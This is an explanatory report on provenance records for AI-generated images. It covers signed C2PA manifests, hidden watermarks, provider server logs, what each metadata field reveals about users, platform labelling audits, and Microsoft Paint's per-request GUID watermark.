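# Provenance records for AI-generated images: what to record, and what hashed user identifiers reveal

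## What a provenance record is and where it is kept

A provenance record is all the information anyone keeps about how an image was made: which program produced it, when, from what instructions and at whose request. The company that runs an AI image generator usually writes the record, because it receives the request and sends back the image. Some of the record travels with the image, and some stays on the company's computers. Where each part is kept largely determines who can read it, who can falsify it and how long it lasts.

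### One image, from prompt to repost

Suppose a designer with a developer account at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, sends its image service the prompt "a flooded high street at dusk, seen from a bridge". The request arrives with credentials that identify the account, since the company has to bill someone, and the server writes an entry in its log. The model produces the picture. Software then changes the pixels very slightly, in a pattern that no viewer will notice but that a detector can later recognise. Finally it attaches a signed block of data to the file, with the company's name, the model and the time. (The order matters: the signed block depends on the exact contents of the file, so a later change to the pixels would invalidate it.)

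The designer downloads the file and posts it on a social network. The network shrinks and recompresses the picture, and the signed block disappears. A stranger takes a screenshot, crops it a little and reposts it with a caption claiming that the flood happened that morning. This copy has none of the original's metadata, but its pixels probably still contain the hidden pattern. The log entry is still on OpenAI's server, because changes to copies of the picture don't affect it.

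OpenAI's system works roughly this way today. According to OpenAI's help pages, images from ChatGPT and from its API, which lets other software use its models, contain both the signed metadata and the hidden pattern.

### Embedded metadata

Embedded metadata is descriptive data stored in the image file alongside the pixels. Anyone who has the file can read it. Cameras and photo agencies have long used the Exif and IPTC formats for this, and anyone can edit metadata in those formats. The Microsoft study *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026) classes them as non-secure because they lack a signature to protect the information, so a person can type in a new date and no check will fail.

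The main attempt to fix this comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA, a standards body of more than 300 organisations and individuals that draws on earlier projects at Adobe, the BBC and Microsoft. Its standard defines a digitally signed block of metadata called a manifest, known publicly as Content Credentials. According to a C2PA white paper (2025), a manifest contains assertions, which are individual statements about the image, a claim that ties them together, and a signature that covers the claim. Every manifest must include an assertion about what the signer did to the image (such as "created" or "edited") and another that binds the manifest to that file. The standard lists about twenty kinds of assertion and lets anyone add more. A manifest can also include the user's prompt.

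Provenance records rely on two pieces of cryptography. The first is the hash, a fixed-length value calculated from some input. The same input always gives the same hash, and the calculation is hard to run backwards. Guessing the input and testing the guess is often much easier, which matters especially when the input is an email address. SHA-256, a common hash function that C2PA mentions in its explainer, turns the word "hello" into 64 characters that begin 2cf24dba. With a capital H, the result begins 185f8db3 and looks unrelated to the first. Changing one pixel of a picture also gives a hash that looks unrelated to the original.

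A digital signature builds on the hash. The signer holds a private key and publishes a matching public key. *MetaSeal* (2025) describes the usual procedure, in which the signer uses the private key to sign a hash of the content. Anyone with the public key can then recover that hash and compare it with a newly computed one. If someone changes the time in the flood picture's manifest from 18:34 on 27 July to 09:00, the two hashes no longer match and the check fails. To make it pass again under OpenAI's name, the forger would need OpenAI's private key.

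Anyone can alter a manifest, but a competent check will catch the alteration. Deleting the whole manifest, however, leaves an ordinary image file, so the deletion can go unnoticed. Susser, Thickstun and Vidan (2026), in *From Forensics to Ecosystems*, call this a fundamental issue with the approach. Most deletions aren't malicious. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) lists uploads, downloads, resizing, file format changes and screenshots as ordinary events that can strip or break the metadata.

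A valid signature shows who signed the data and that nobody has changed it since. C2PA states explicitly that this does not make the statements in it true. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), which summarises a technical study of the C2PA specifications, advises against relying on them yet for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence.

### The watermark

A watermark is a machine-readable signal hidden in an image's pixels. OpenAI uses SynthID, a system from Google DeepMind. Susser and colleagues point out that an AI watermark should remain detectable after fairly heavy alteration, unlike a signature, which should break when someone alters the document.

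Reading a watermark requires a detector, and whoever controls the watermark decides who gets one. Young and colleagues distinguish private watermarks, which only a small group such as the company's employees can read, from restricted ones, which the owner licenses to trusted parties such as journalists or platforms, and public ones. Open access is risky because someone with unlimited use of a detector can keep adjusting a marked picture until the detector no longer finds the mark, a technique known as an oracle attack. OpenAI offers a public page and an API for checking images, but sets strict rate limits on the API and forbids repeated queries aimed at removing the mark.

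A watermark is harder to change than a caption, but a skilled attacker may be able to remove one or add one to an image where it does not belong. Young and colleagues expect advanced adversaries, such as governments, to be able to defeat both watermarks and signed metadata. Ordinary handling can also damage a watermark. OpenAI says that SynthID should withstand light edits and screenshots, but that heavy cropping or compression can make it undetectable.

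Detection is also statistical, so a detector sometimes reports a watermark in an unmarked image. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026) tested openly available watermarks and found that, for every version of the popular system TrustMark, the standard detector reported a watermark in between 5.9% and 15.3% of unmarked images. The paper's remedy is to test for a specific expected message, which requires the verifier to already have a particular record in mind.

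Watermarks hold very little data, perhaps only a short code, whereas a manifest has room for paragraphs. In OpenAI's *Content provenance* guide for developers, the sample result for a detected SynthID mark leaves the model and time fields empty. That watermark establishes only that an OpenAI tool probably processed the picture.

### Getting a lost manifest back

A short code is enough, however, to look something up, and soft bindings rely on this. A soft binding is C2PA's term for an identifier that can lead from a picture back to its manifest after the two have been separated. C2PA's *Content Credentials* specification allows two kinds, watermarks and fingerprints. A fingerprint is a value computed from the picture's visible content. Unlike an ordinary hash, it is supposed to stay nearly the same when someone resizes or recompresses the picture.

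To use a watermark, the provider stores a copy of the manifest in an online database, called a manifest repository, and hides a short identifier in the image's pixels. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Durable Content Credentials* says the watermark should also indicate which repository to query. To recover the manifest for a stripped copy, a checker extracts the identifier and sends it to the repository, which returns the manifest. A fingerprint needs no hidden identifier, because the checker computes it from the copy and searches for a near match. C2PA recommends that a person review the results, since near matches can be wrong.

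The risk of a wrong match grows with the size of the database. Kazempourradi and colleagues estimate that a service with millions of images needs a false-match rate of one in ten million comparisons or lower to avoid attaching one person's provenance to another person's picture. When they ran watermarks and fingerprints on the same damaged copies, at least one of the two methods worked for 69% of the images. This is much better than a manifest alone, which is lost when someone takes a screenshot, but almost a third of the copies still could not be linked to their provenance records.

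Soft bindings carry privacy risks. C2PA does not run the repositories, and their operators set their own policies on user privacy. Depending on the design, a person who looks up a picture sends the operator either the identifier alone or the entire picture. Fingerprints can also reveal what a picture looks like. Kazempourradi and colleagues point to attacks that reconstruct recognisable images from several widely used types of fingerprint, and a manifest that uses a fingerprint as a soft binding contains it in readable form.

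### The server log

The server log is the provider's record of each request, normally tied to an account. Only the provider's staff and anyone the provider gives access to can read it directly. The provider can also change it, and outsiders have no public signature to check and usually no second copy to compare it with. A court or journalist who receives an extract therefore has to trust that the provider has not altered it, while a reader of a signed manifest can check the signature.

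Cropping or taking a screenshot of an image doesn't affect a log, but the log may be deleted over time. OpenAI keeps abuse monitoring logs for its API customers, which may include prompts and responses, for up to 30 days by default. It can keep them longer where the law requires it or where it reasonably needs them to protect its services or other people. Customers can also apply for Zero Data Retention, which excludes their content from these logs and is available for image generation. If a classifier flags an uploaded image as possible child sexual abuse material, OpenAI keeps the image for manual review whatever the customer's settings. OpenAI classes account details, billing information and usage statistics separately as "system data", so it may still hold information about a customer whose content log is empty.

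If the flood picture causes trouble on day 40, its watermark may well still be detectable after the logged prompt and image are gone. Even if those records still exist, an investigator has to find the right entry among a very large number. That requires something that links the picture to the request that produced it, such as a generation identifier, which is unique to each request.

### Made by AI, by which system, for which account

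People use a provenance record to find out whether AI made an image, which system made it, and which account requested it. Each question requires different data to answer, but people discussing provenance often treat them as one.

To label the flood picture "AI-generated", a social network only needs to know whether AI made it. It does not need the name of the model or the designer, so a watermark that carries no message would be enough. However, OpenAI warns that its signals do not show how much of a picture its tools generated, or whether the model was editing something the user had uploaded. A real photograph with a retouched sky could therefore give the same result as a wholly synthetic scene.

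System attribution means establishing which provider and model made an image. Fact-checkers can use it to find out which company to contact, and companies can use it to recognise their own output. A signed manifest works well for this as long as it survives. The sample result in OpenAI's developer guide lists the issuer as "OpenAI OpCo, LLC", the model as "gpt-image" and the time to the second.

User attribution means establishing which account requested the image, and holding a person responsible depends on it. Even then, the account may not identify the person who used it, since people share and steal passwords. *Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* (2026) argues that existing provenance standards address whether a claimed tool produced an image but leave open who is responsible for a harmful use of it. OpenAI's system leaves this open by design, as its signals include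 no details about the user, the organisation or the prompt. OpenAI also tells developers in its guide not to infer an account or a creator from a result. For the flood picture, the link to the designer exists only on the server.

Finding no signal answers none of these questions. The picture may be from a camera, from another company's generator, or a screenshot of an image from the same generator. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats the presence of a manifest as evidence but draws no conclusion from its absence, and recommends using manifests alongside watermarks and logs. Susser and colleagues explain that doing better would require people to treat missing metadata as suspicious, which is only fair if genuine photographs and drawings have metadata too. That would extend record-keeping from users of AI to nearly everyone who publishes a picture.

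### Pseudonyms, linkability and the central problem

The server log expires, and only one company can read it. One remedy, which *Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* proposes, is to embed user-identifying information in the generated content itself, so that investigators could trace an image after someone misuses it.

Few designers would want their names in every file, so a provider might use a pseudonym, a label that replaces a person's identity but that someone with further information can trace back to the person. The flood picture could contain "user-4471", while the provider keeps a private table linking 4471 to the designer's account, so a stranger who reads the label does not learn the designer's name.

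However, if the same label also appears in a caricature of the local mayor, anyone who reads both files can tell that one account made both pictures. Linkability is this ability to tell that two images came from the same user without knowing who that is. It requires no access to the provider's table.

Linkability helps an investigator when thirty fake flood pictures appear in one afternoon, because matching labels point to a single culprit. The mayor's office might want it just as much, for worse reasons. A label that is the same every time, survives copying and can be read without anyone's permission is useful for both accountability and surveillance. This is the central problem in deciding what a provenance record should contain.

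The World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* notes that C2PA's own documentation lists loss of control over personal information and enforced suppression of speech among the harms that could result from using the standard. C2PA leaves the identity of people and organisations out of its core specification, though extensions allow a creator to add it. The EU's code of practice on marking AI content encourages richer metadata "without including privacy-sensitive or business-sensitive information", in a passage quoted by IPTC, the press-technology standards body.

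Leaving the user identifier out of the file reduces the number of people who can track the designer, from everyone with copies of the pictures to the provider and anyone who can persuade or compel it to check its logs. The provider can still link the pictures to one another through the designer's account for as long as those logs last.

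## What each field contributes to attribution

A provider that leaves the user identifier out of its image files must still decide what else to record. It can record only that AI made the image, or it can add the model, the time, the editing steps and the full prompt. More detail usually helps people checking an image, but some of it also helps anyone trying to identify its creator. Some fields are also much more error-prone than others.

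### A manifest, assertion by assertion

C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to Identify Synthetic and Non-Synthetic Content* (2026) contains sample manifest data for a new image from an invented generator. The central assertion is a list of actions, which for a new image needs only one entry, labelled "c2pa.created". In the sample, this entry gives the time (14:30 UTC on 15 March 2026), the software's name and version (Fabrikam Text2Image 3.5) and a digital source type, which is a standard code for how the image was made.

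The other compulsory assertion, which binds the manifest to the file, is a hash called the hard binding.

Everything else is optional. A provider can add an AI disclosure assertion with the model's type, its name, a web address that identifies it and the degree of human involvement (for example, "prompt_guided"). It can also list the model's inputs, such as the prompt, reference images and settings, each as a separate "ingredient". The manifest itself has an identifier, made up of "urn:c2pa:" followed by a long random value.

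None of the compulsory fields identifies the user. Commercial generators seem to follow the same pattern. In samples Bray (2025) presented at an IPTC conference, a ChatGPT image has the source type for wholly AI-generated media. Adobe says the data it attaches automatically may include the application, the model, whether AI generated or modified the content, the date and time, and a unique identifier. Users can't turn this off for content covered by the new transparency laws. Google's C2PA code runs in nearly 40 products and has handled tens of billions of generated files (Hanna, 2026, *Introducing Credentio*), so small choices about these fields affect many images.

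### The AI-generated flag

The digital source type comes from a vocabulary that IPTC maintains, and C2PA uses three of its values for generative AI. "trainedAlgorithmicMedia" means that a model made the whole image without using existing media as a main input. "compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia" means that someone used AI to improve or alter an existing image. "compositeSynthetic" means that the image is a mixture of elements, at least one of which is AI-generated.

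A social network may not need these distinctions, but a newspaper would want them. If the designer from the earlier example had uploaded a photograph of a real, dry high street and asked for water to be added, the picture would show a false event in a real place. A manifest can make the flag more precise by giving the coordinates of the altered area. One of C2PA's examples marks a rectangle of 415 by 390 pixels from which the software removed a tree.

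The flag is the easiest field to justify because it discloses almost nothing about the user, but it can still be wrong. *Questions Regarding OpenAI's Implementation of the C2PA Standard for Generative AI Images*, an undated post by a master's student on OpenAI's developer forum, reports that ChatGPT images had a separate field, "is_ai_generated", set to false. This is one person's report, probably about older files, but a signature can't catch this kind of mistake.

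When the AI flag is in ordinary unsigned metadata, a forger can delete it from a fake or add it to a genuine photograph to discredit it. Signing makes it harder to discredit a genuine photograph this way, but someone can still ask an AI editor for a trivial change and circulate the result, whose manifest will correctly record that AI modified it.

### Provider, model and version

The provider's name determines whom to ask about an image, so it should identify a legal entity that holds records rather than a brand. In a C2PA manifest, the signature is the best evidence of the provider's identity, rather than a name in a text field. Resellers make it harder to know whom to ask. OpenAI says watermark coverage varies for its models on Microsoft's Azure cloud service, so an image from an OpenAI model may have no OpenAI signal, and the useful log may belong to another company.

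The model version is most useful when a release turns out to have a fault. Suppose Fabrikam discovers that version 3.5 of its generator can produce convincing pictures of private individuals from their names, and fixes this in version 3.6. If files record the version, a platform can search for pictures from the faulty release, and a victim can show that a disputed picture came from that release. Without the version, nobody outside the company can separate the affected images from Fabrikam's others.

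Versions also matter in disputes about what a system could do on a given date. A politician might claim that a compromising photograph from March is an AI fake, and the provider might reply that its model couldn't render faces that well at the time. Testing either claim requires the exact model, because companies often replace a product's model without renaming the product.

Current records are often too vague to identify the specific model. OpenAI's sample result gives only "gpt-image", although OpenAI has offered models called gpt-image-1 and gpt-image-1.5. (OpenAI's signals don't cover API output from those two, because it plans to retire them soon.) According to Google's C2PA documentation, its manifests name "Google Media Processing Services" as the app or device for more than a dozen image, video and music models, so the name clearly identifies Google but hardly narrows down the model.

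C2PA's AI disclosure assertion could fix this, but its only required field is the model type. Google's published code for the assertion gives ONNX and Flax as examples of types. ONNX is a file format and Flax is a programming library, and many unrelated models use them, so a provider can comply without disclosing which model it used. Even an exact model name would not identify the safety filters around the model, which a provider can change overnight. The provider should probably log the filter settings as well, to help investigate safety failures.

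Newer fields in ordinary photo metadata record some of the same information. IPTC added four properties for AI images to its standard in November 2025. They record the AI system used, its version "if known", the prompt information and the prompt writer's name. An IPTC (2025) draft had combined the model's name and version in one field and proposed another field for reference images. The final release separates the name from the version and drops the field for reference images.

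Riecks (2025), in *Proposed Fields to Record generative AI details*, lists reasons for such fields, including tracking or blocking the output of a particular system and regenerating a picture when a better model comes out. Most of these uses concern managing a picture library, and the fields suit that purpose better than an investigation. They are free text, and IPTC's examples for "AI System Used" include just "ChatGPT", a product that has used several image models. Like other IPTC metadata, the fields are easy to alter unless a signature covers them.

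A model's name usually reveals little about the user, since millions of people may use the same model. But if a company has trained a private model for a single client, the model's name identifies that client about as well as an account number would.

### Time of creation

The generator's software sets the creation time in a manifest. The signature protects that time from tampering by outsiders, but the provider can enter any creation time. A server whose clock is wrong will also record the wrong time, and the signature will still be valid.

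A trusted timestamp comes from a second organisation, called a time-stamping authority. The provider sends it a hash of the data, and the authority adds the time from its own clock, signs the two together and returns the result. The provider could not then backdate an image without the authority's help or private key. C2PA maintains a list of the certificate issuers whose time-stamping authorities it trusts.

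If a provider makes a picture on Monday and waits until Friday to have it stamped, the timestamp proves that the signed data existed by Friday, but not how much earlier the model made the picture. Proof that a picture existed by a certain date is often enough. Suppose the town in the designer's picture really floods on 28 July, and the picture circulates as a photograph of the damage. A trusted timestamp from 27 July shows that the picture existed before the flood, while the same date typed in by the company would convince only people who already trusted the company.

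Timestamps also help old signatures stay useful. Signing certificates expire, and issuers revoke them if someone steals the key. A trusted timestamp lets a checker establish years later that the provider signed while its certificate was still valid.

The precision needed for the time depends on its use. The date alone would settle the argument about the flood. Finding one request in a server log is harder. A service that makes ten billion images a year averages more than 300 a second, so even a time correct to the second leaves hundreds of candidates. Precise times also reduce privacy, since a series of them can help identify a person even when no field contains their name.

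### Content identifier and hash

A content identifier distinguishes one image, or one manifest, from all others, so it only has to be unique. C2PA's manifest identifier contains 122 random bits, which makes accidental repeats not a practical concern. Someone who compares the identifiers in two images can't tell from them whether the same person made both.

The provider can trace an image's random identifier to an account if its log stores the identifier beside the account number, while strangers see only a random value. An identifier made from a customer number and a running count, such as 4471-0092, would let anyone group that customer's images and estimate how many there were.

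If a forger copies the flood picture's manifest into another image, the hash in the hard binding won't match. It also won't match if someone innocently crops the picture in an old photo editor. According to Google's C2PA documentation, any change made with a tool that doesn't support the standard counts as tampering.

A successful check may also cover less of a file than people assume. Since version 2.2, released in May 2025, C2PA has allowed the hash to leave out the parts of a file that hold traditional metadata. A file can therefore pass the check even if someone added an IPTC prompt writer's name after it was signed.

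A provider can also log a hash of every image on its server and use it to recognise an exact copy later without storing the picture. This works well for an original download but not for a screenshot. The hash alone reveals little about the user, although anyone who already has the same file can confirm that it matches the hash.

### Edit history

An edit history shows how an image reached its present form. It can separate what a generator made from what a person changed afterwards, and if the image was made with two companies' tools, it can identify both. An investigator may need this when the objectionable element came from the second tool.

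These histories can be detailed. Bray's samples include one from Adobe's photo editor Lightroom with an exposure setting of 60, a sharpness setting of 52 and a rotated crop. They can also have gaps, because a program that doesn't support C2PA adds nothing to the list. C2PA now recommends marking each list of actions as complete or incomplete, but the marking is again reliable only if the software that writes it has complete information and records it truthfully.

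The main privacy risk is that the record can reveal what the user removed. In C2PA's example of the removed tree, the description identifies the missing object. If that object were a child or a street sign, the description would reveal some of the information the edit was meant to hide. A manifest can also contain thumbnails of its ingredients, so a cropped picture may come with a small copy of the uncropped original.

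C2PA allows later software to redact many kinds of assertion when it uses an image as an ingredient in something new, but the software must leave a notice of the type of assertion removed. C2PA doesn't allow redaction of the list of actions, because it considers the list essential to understanding the image. A user who regrets a description in that list can delete the whole manifest but can't redact the one entry without breaking the standard's rules.

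### Prompt and seed

The prompt is the best evidence of what the user asked for, and therefore of their intent. A request for "a flooded high street, film concept art" suggests a different purpose from "a realistic phone photo of today's flood", even if the two images look alike. The prompt is weaker evidence of who made the request, since anyone can type the same words.

A prompt field is reliable only if it specifies whose words it contains. Some services rewrite a prompt before passing it to the model, and users shouldn't have to answer for phrases the software added. IPTC's field covers the information "given to the generative AI service", which suggests it means the user's version. The field is also editable text, so someone could insert an incriminating prompt later.

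A seed is a number that fixes the random starting point of a generation. With the same model, prompt, seed and settings, a generator will often produce the same image or a very similar one, though differences between computers may change the result. An investigator with access to the model could try to recreate a disputed picture, and a match would be strong evidence that the named system could have made it. All the settings have to be right for this to work. C2PA's example records the seed 2847391052 along with the number of steps (50), a setting for how closely the image should follow the prompt (7.5) and the sampling method.

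A randomly chosen seed reveals nothing about the user, but a user who always chooses the same unusual seed, perhaps a birthday, creates a weak link between their pictures. Prompts carry a much greater risk because people put clients' names, unpublished plans and medical details into them. C2PA warns that prompts may contain personal information and advises software makers to obtain consent before embedding them. The designer's prompt could go into the file with little risk, but a provider can't know in advance which prompts are harmless, so leaving them all out is the safer default.

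### User identifiers and the change in C2PA 2.0

The user identifier is the only field meant solely to attribute an image to a user. It must match only one account, because an identifier that matches two could lead investigators to the wrong person. A name typed into metadata is poor evidence, and an identifier that the provider writes and signs is much better, though it still identifies only an account and not necessarily the person who used it.

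Early versions of C2PA had fields for identifying people. Version 2.0, from January 2024, removed the "actors" field from the list of actions, removed identified humans from the data about assertions, and stopped using "actor" to represent people and organisations. Its new default list of trusted signers was for hardware and software. In its harms assessment, C2PA (2024) states that "controlled assertions cannot include explicit personally identifiable information" from version 2.0 onwards. The assessment also lists a potential harm from AI tools that require people to sign in with personal information and then include that information in their Content Credentials.

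The rule still leaves room for identifying information. A provider can define custom fields, and C2PA's guide suggests them for extra information. A prompt can contain a name even if its field wasn't designed for one. The word "explicit" also matters, because a hashed email address contains no readable name but may still lead to one person.

IPTC, by contrast, added a field for the prompt writer's name in 2025. It cautions that this person should not count as the image's creator, and Riecks advises leaving the creator field empty for AI images. The name is useful within an agency that wants to credit its staff, but once the image leaves the agency, anyone with the file can read the name. One image can therefore contain both a C2PA manifest without any names and an IPTC field that names the prompt writer.

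### Files that record far too much

ComfyUI, a popular open-source program for generating images, shows how a field meant for reproducibility can expose the program's users. They build a process by connecting boxes called nodes on a canvas. When the program saves an image as a PNG, it adds one block of text describing the steps that ran and another describing the entire canvas. The second block lets anyone who opens the file load the same process.

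In 2026 Luke Marshall of the security company Truffle Security examined 2.49 million image attachments from ten AI-art communities on the chat service Discord. *API Keys Leaking in PNG Metadata of AI Images* reports that 159,752 of them contained ComfyUI metadata. Of these, 681 (about one in 235) contained a working API key, a secret code that lets software use a paid service at the key owner's expense. Another 5,782 images contained material such as full instructions for a language model or private notes left on the canvas, and 7,477 contained the path to a home folder, which normally includes the user's login name.

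Most of the keys came from nodes written by outside developers. ComfyUI's official nodes mask credentials, but the program gives other developers no special input for secrets, so they use ordinary text boxes and ComfyUI saves whatever is in them. Switching a node off doesn't help, because the second block still includes everything on the canvas. The open-source server has a setting that disables the metadata, but the desktop application doesn't offer it.

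Some files also contained GPS coordinates from phone photographs that users had supplied as inputs. In a few cases, the coordinates pointed to a residential neighbourhood. None of these fields was designed to track users, but a login name, a location or a key can be used to do so.

The most exposed key appeared in 49 different images. It works as an accidental pseudonym, since anyone could use it to group those images, and the company that issued it could presumably look up the account. But the images may not all come from one person. ComfyUI users share their workflows, so a second person may have loaded the first person's workflow, with the key still in it, and made new images. An investigator who treated the key as proof of identity might then accuse the person whose key had leaked.

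These figures come from communities where people swap ComfyUI files on purpose, so they are weak evidence of how often AI images in general leak secrets. Commercial services that write the metadata on their own servers have no reason to include a home folder. It is safer for a record's designer to list the fields that may go into a file, because software that saves everything will eventually save something private.

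### How often platforms read or remove the data

This detail is useful to the public only if it reaches them. Social networks can ignore a signal when someone uploads an image, or remove it from the copy that other people download. Researchers have measured the first failure much more thoroughly.

For an audit published in October 2025, the news outlet Indicator made 516 posts with AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Indicator repeated the audit in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest had the highest labelling rate, at 67%. YouTube labelled about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled only 15 of 105 images.

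The most recent test covers more generators with far fewer files. In *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) uploaded 17 files from ten AI tools to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube on 21 September 2026. After 24 hours the platforms had labelled 36 of 59 uploads, or 61%. They had labelled 16 of the 27 still-image uploads, with eight of nine on Instagram and four of nine on both TikTok and X. Instagram may have improved a great deal since March, but the results aren't directly comparable because this test used nine pictures from nine tools and the earlier one used 105 pictures from three companies. Some labels on Instagram and YouTube appear only in the post's description, one or two clicks away.

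Missing signals explain only a small part of the failures, since the researchers could detect signals in 15 of the 17 files with free tools. TikTok says it reads C2PA metadata, but it didn't label the OpenAI or Adobe image, both of which had verifiable manifests. No platform labeled the image from Kling AI, which had AI metadata and a visible watermark.

Whether a platform labels an image seems to depend partly on where in the file the generator writes the flag. After the March audit, IPTC noted that Meta AI put the digital source type in ordinary photo metadata, while OpenAI and Google put the same term in a C2PA manifest. Instagram recognised some of Meta AI's images, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. By September, TikTok labelled the one Meta AI image in the test, but X still missed it.

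Rijsbosch and colleagues then downloaded copies of the posts where they could. Most of the original signals were gone. Those that remained were ones that OpenAI's and Google's verification tools could detect, which is consistent with watermarks surviving where metadata doesn't. TikTok consistently added C2PA data about its own label to the downloads, so a later viewer could learn that TikTok considered the picture AI-generated but might lose the generator's more detailed account. The researchers don't give a stripping rate for each platform, and download options differed, so the test doesn't support a precise percentage.

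AI tools may also remove the data. In another forum post, *Are C2PA metadata chunks intentionally stripped from images uploaded to ChatGPT?*, a user reported that an OpenAI image lost its manifest when it was uploaded to ChatGPT. The evidence was ChatGPT's description of the file, which isn't very reliable, but it wouldn't be unusual for an upload system to discard metadata.

For now, embedded fields will probably help people who have the original file but be missing from many of the copies that cause trouble. This weakens the case for embedding sensitive details, which put the user's privacy at risk as soon as the file leaves their computer but may never reach an investigator.

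### The fields compared

The ratings below are rough judgements that assume the provider wrote and signed the data and that it is still attached to the image. Unsigned text is less trustworthy in every row.

| Field | Value for system attribution | Value for user attribution | Privacy cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-generated flag | Low: shows that AI was involved | None | Very low |
| Provider | High | Indirect: shows who may hold the log | Low |
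| Model and version | High if exact | Low, except for private models | Low, except for private models |
| Creation time | Moderate, alongside the version | Moderate: narrows a log search | Moderate if precise |
| Random content identifier | Low without a matching record | High for whoever holds the log | Low towards strangers |
| Hash of the image | High for an exact copy in the provider's records | High for an exact copy in an account log | Low |
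| Edit history | Moderate: can show which tools contributed | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| Prompt | Low to moderate | Moderate: mainly evidence of intent | High |
| Seed and settings | Moderate to high with access to the model | Low | Low if the seed is random |
| User identifier | None | High | Very high |

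## How an image is traced to an account

An investigator can trace a random content identifier to an account only through the provider's log. The provider can instead use a fixed watermark as a user identifier, assigning one to each account and hiding it in every image the account makes. It then needs only a list of accounts and their watermarks to trace an image.

The two methods fail in different ways. An innocent user is also more likely to clear their name if the image is traced through a log, since the log may show that they asked for a different picture.

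### A random identifier and a log entry

If the provider of the flood picture used a random generation identifier, tracing would work like this:

1. The designer sends the prompt. The server checks the account's credentials and generates a random number 128 bits long.
2. The server adds an entry to its log with the number, the account, the time and perhaps the prompt.
3. Software hides the number in the pixels of the finished picture, and may also write it into the manifest.
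4. Later, an investigator sends the provider a copy of the picture, and the provider's decoder extracts the number.
5. The provider searches its log for the number and finds the designer's account.

The search requires an exact match, so a single uncorrected bit error will almost certainly make it return nothing rather than another user's entry. In a log of ten billion entries, the chance that a random 128-bit number matches any of them is about 3 in 10<sup>29</sup>. Damage to an image is therefore much more likely to let a guilty user escape than to incriminate an innocent one.

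Once the provider deletes the log entry, the number can no longer be linked to an account, so a short retention period means older pictures can't be traced this way.

### The Paint and Photos case

In August 2026 Xusheng Li, a developer at the software company Vector 35, described a system of this kind in Paint and Photos, the drawing program and default image manager that come with Windows (Li, 2026, *Microsoft Paint and Photos Embed Server-Issued GUIDs as Invisible Watermarks*). Li wanted to know how Paint generates AI images and expected it to call a remote server, but found that it included AI models that run on the user's own computer. It also included a file called Watermarker.dll, which seemed far too big just to stamp the small Copilot logo that Paint can add to AI images. Li asked an AI system to check the file for an invisible watermark as well, and the file had one.

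On Copilot+ PCs, which have a chip for running AI models, Paint can generate a picture locally. But it still sends the prompt and the chosen style to Microsoft, where a server checks them for harmful content. According to the security news site CyberInsider, the server returns a revised prompt, an identifier for the prompt and a separate "watermarkId". The watermarkId is a GUID, or globally unique identifier, a type of 16-byte value that Windows uses to label many kinds of objects. Paint generates the picture, runs safety checks on it and hides the GUID in its pixels.

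Li found that the hidden message has 18 bytes, or 144 bits: a fixed first byte, the 16 bytes of the GUID and a final byte calculated by adding those 16 together. The software must place every bit in the picture at least three times, presumably so that a decoder can use the value most copies share if some are damaged. The final byte lets a decoder detect many of the remaining errors but not correct them. Random data would have the right first and last bytes only about once in 65,536 tries.

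Office Watch's *Microsoft AI Images can Carry Your Personal ID Tag* (2026) reports that the watermark changed 193,376 of the 262,144 pixels in a 512-by-512 test image, or nearly 74%. The changes are too small to see. Users can turn off the visible Copilot logo, but this does not affect the hidden mark. If watermarking fails, Paint reports an error and withholds the image. Photos uses the same kind of identifier, but Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft Paint and Photos apps add invisible watermark to AI-generated content* notes that the app logs the error and still returns the image.

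Paint also writes the GUID into the image's C2PA manifest, where anyone with the original file can read it. Users can save AI images directly only in formats that keep the manifest, such as PNG and JPEG.

The server issues a new GUID for each generation request, so two pictures from separate requests contain unrelated values, even if the same person made both. Several reports got this wrong. DoNews' *微软画图与照片应用被曝嵌入AI图片GUID标识符* (2026), a Chinese news brief written by an AI model, claimed that Paint and Photos embed the GDID, a persistent identifier for a Windows device. 0dev's *Microsoft Paint and Photos Embed Hidden 128-Bit Device Identifiers in AI Images* made the same mistake in English. If they were right, every AI picture from one computer would contain the same value, and anyone who could read it could group the pictures. Office Watch calls the GUID a "per user tracking tag", which also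 overstates the link, although Microsoft may well be able to trace the GUID to the user.

Microsoft has most of what it would need to trace an image to an account. Paint's on-device generator requires the user to sign in with a Microsoft account, and Microsoft says that, to prevent abuse, it collects device and user identifiers along with prompts. Paint also sends the previous prompt's identifier with the next request, according to Office Watch, so Microsoft can link the prompts in a session.

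Whether Microsoft's log stores the GUID beside the account is unknown. So is how long any such entry lasts, and which employees can search for it. The privacy section of Microsoft's *Use Image Creator in Paint to generate AI art*, a help page for Paint's cloud-based generator, doesn't mention the GUID or give a retention period. It does say that Microsoft doesn't store the generated images. A forum post by nicolaasjan, in *Microsoft AI watermarks in Paint and Photos are linked to user IDs*, reproduces a press report that is more careful than the post's headline: Microsoft could identify users "in theory", if it associates each prompt with the person who sent it. (The report compares this with the tracking marks that some laser printers add to pages.)

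Microsoft can probably trace a recent Paint picture to an account, since a company that collects user identifiers to investigate abuse would want to search them. But Li's analysis covers only the software on the user's computer, which cannot show what Microsoft keeps on its servers. The system covers only people who use Microsoft's programs. Someone who runs an open image model directly on the same computer gets no GUID and leaves no entry in Microsoft's log.

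### Recovering every bit

The manifest that Li captured lists the watermarking method as "com.microsoft.invismark.1". Microsoft researchers had already published a watermark called InvisMark (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2024). They trained one neural network to hide a message in an image and another to read it. Their watermark can hold 256 bits, while they put the usual limit for earlier methods at under 100.

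The extra room matters because the search for a generation identifier fails if any bit is wrong. Xu and colleagues used 128 bits for the identifier and the rest for error correction. The error-correction bits are calculated from the identifier and let a decoder repair a limited number of mistakes. They then damaged the marked images in 14 ways, including compression, blurring, rotation and cropping, and measured what share of the bits the decoder got right and how often it recovered the whole identifier.

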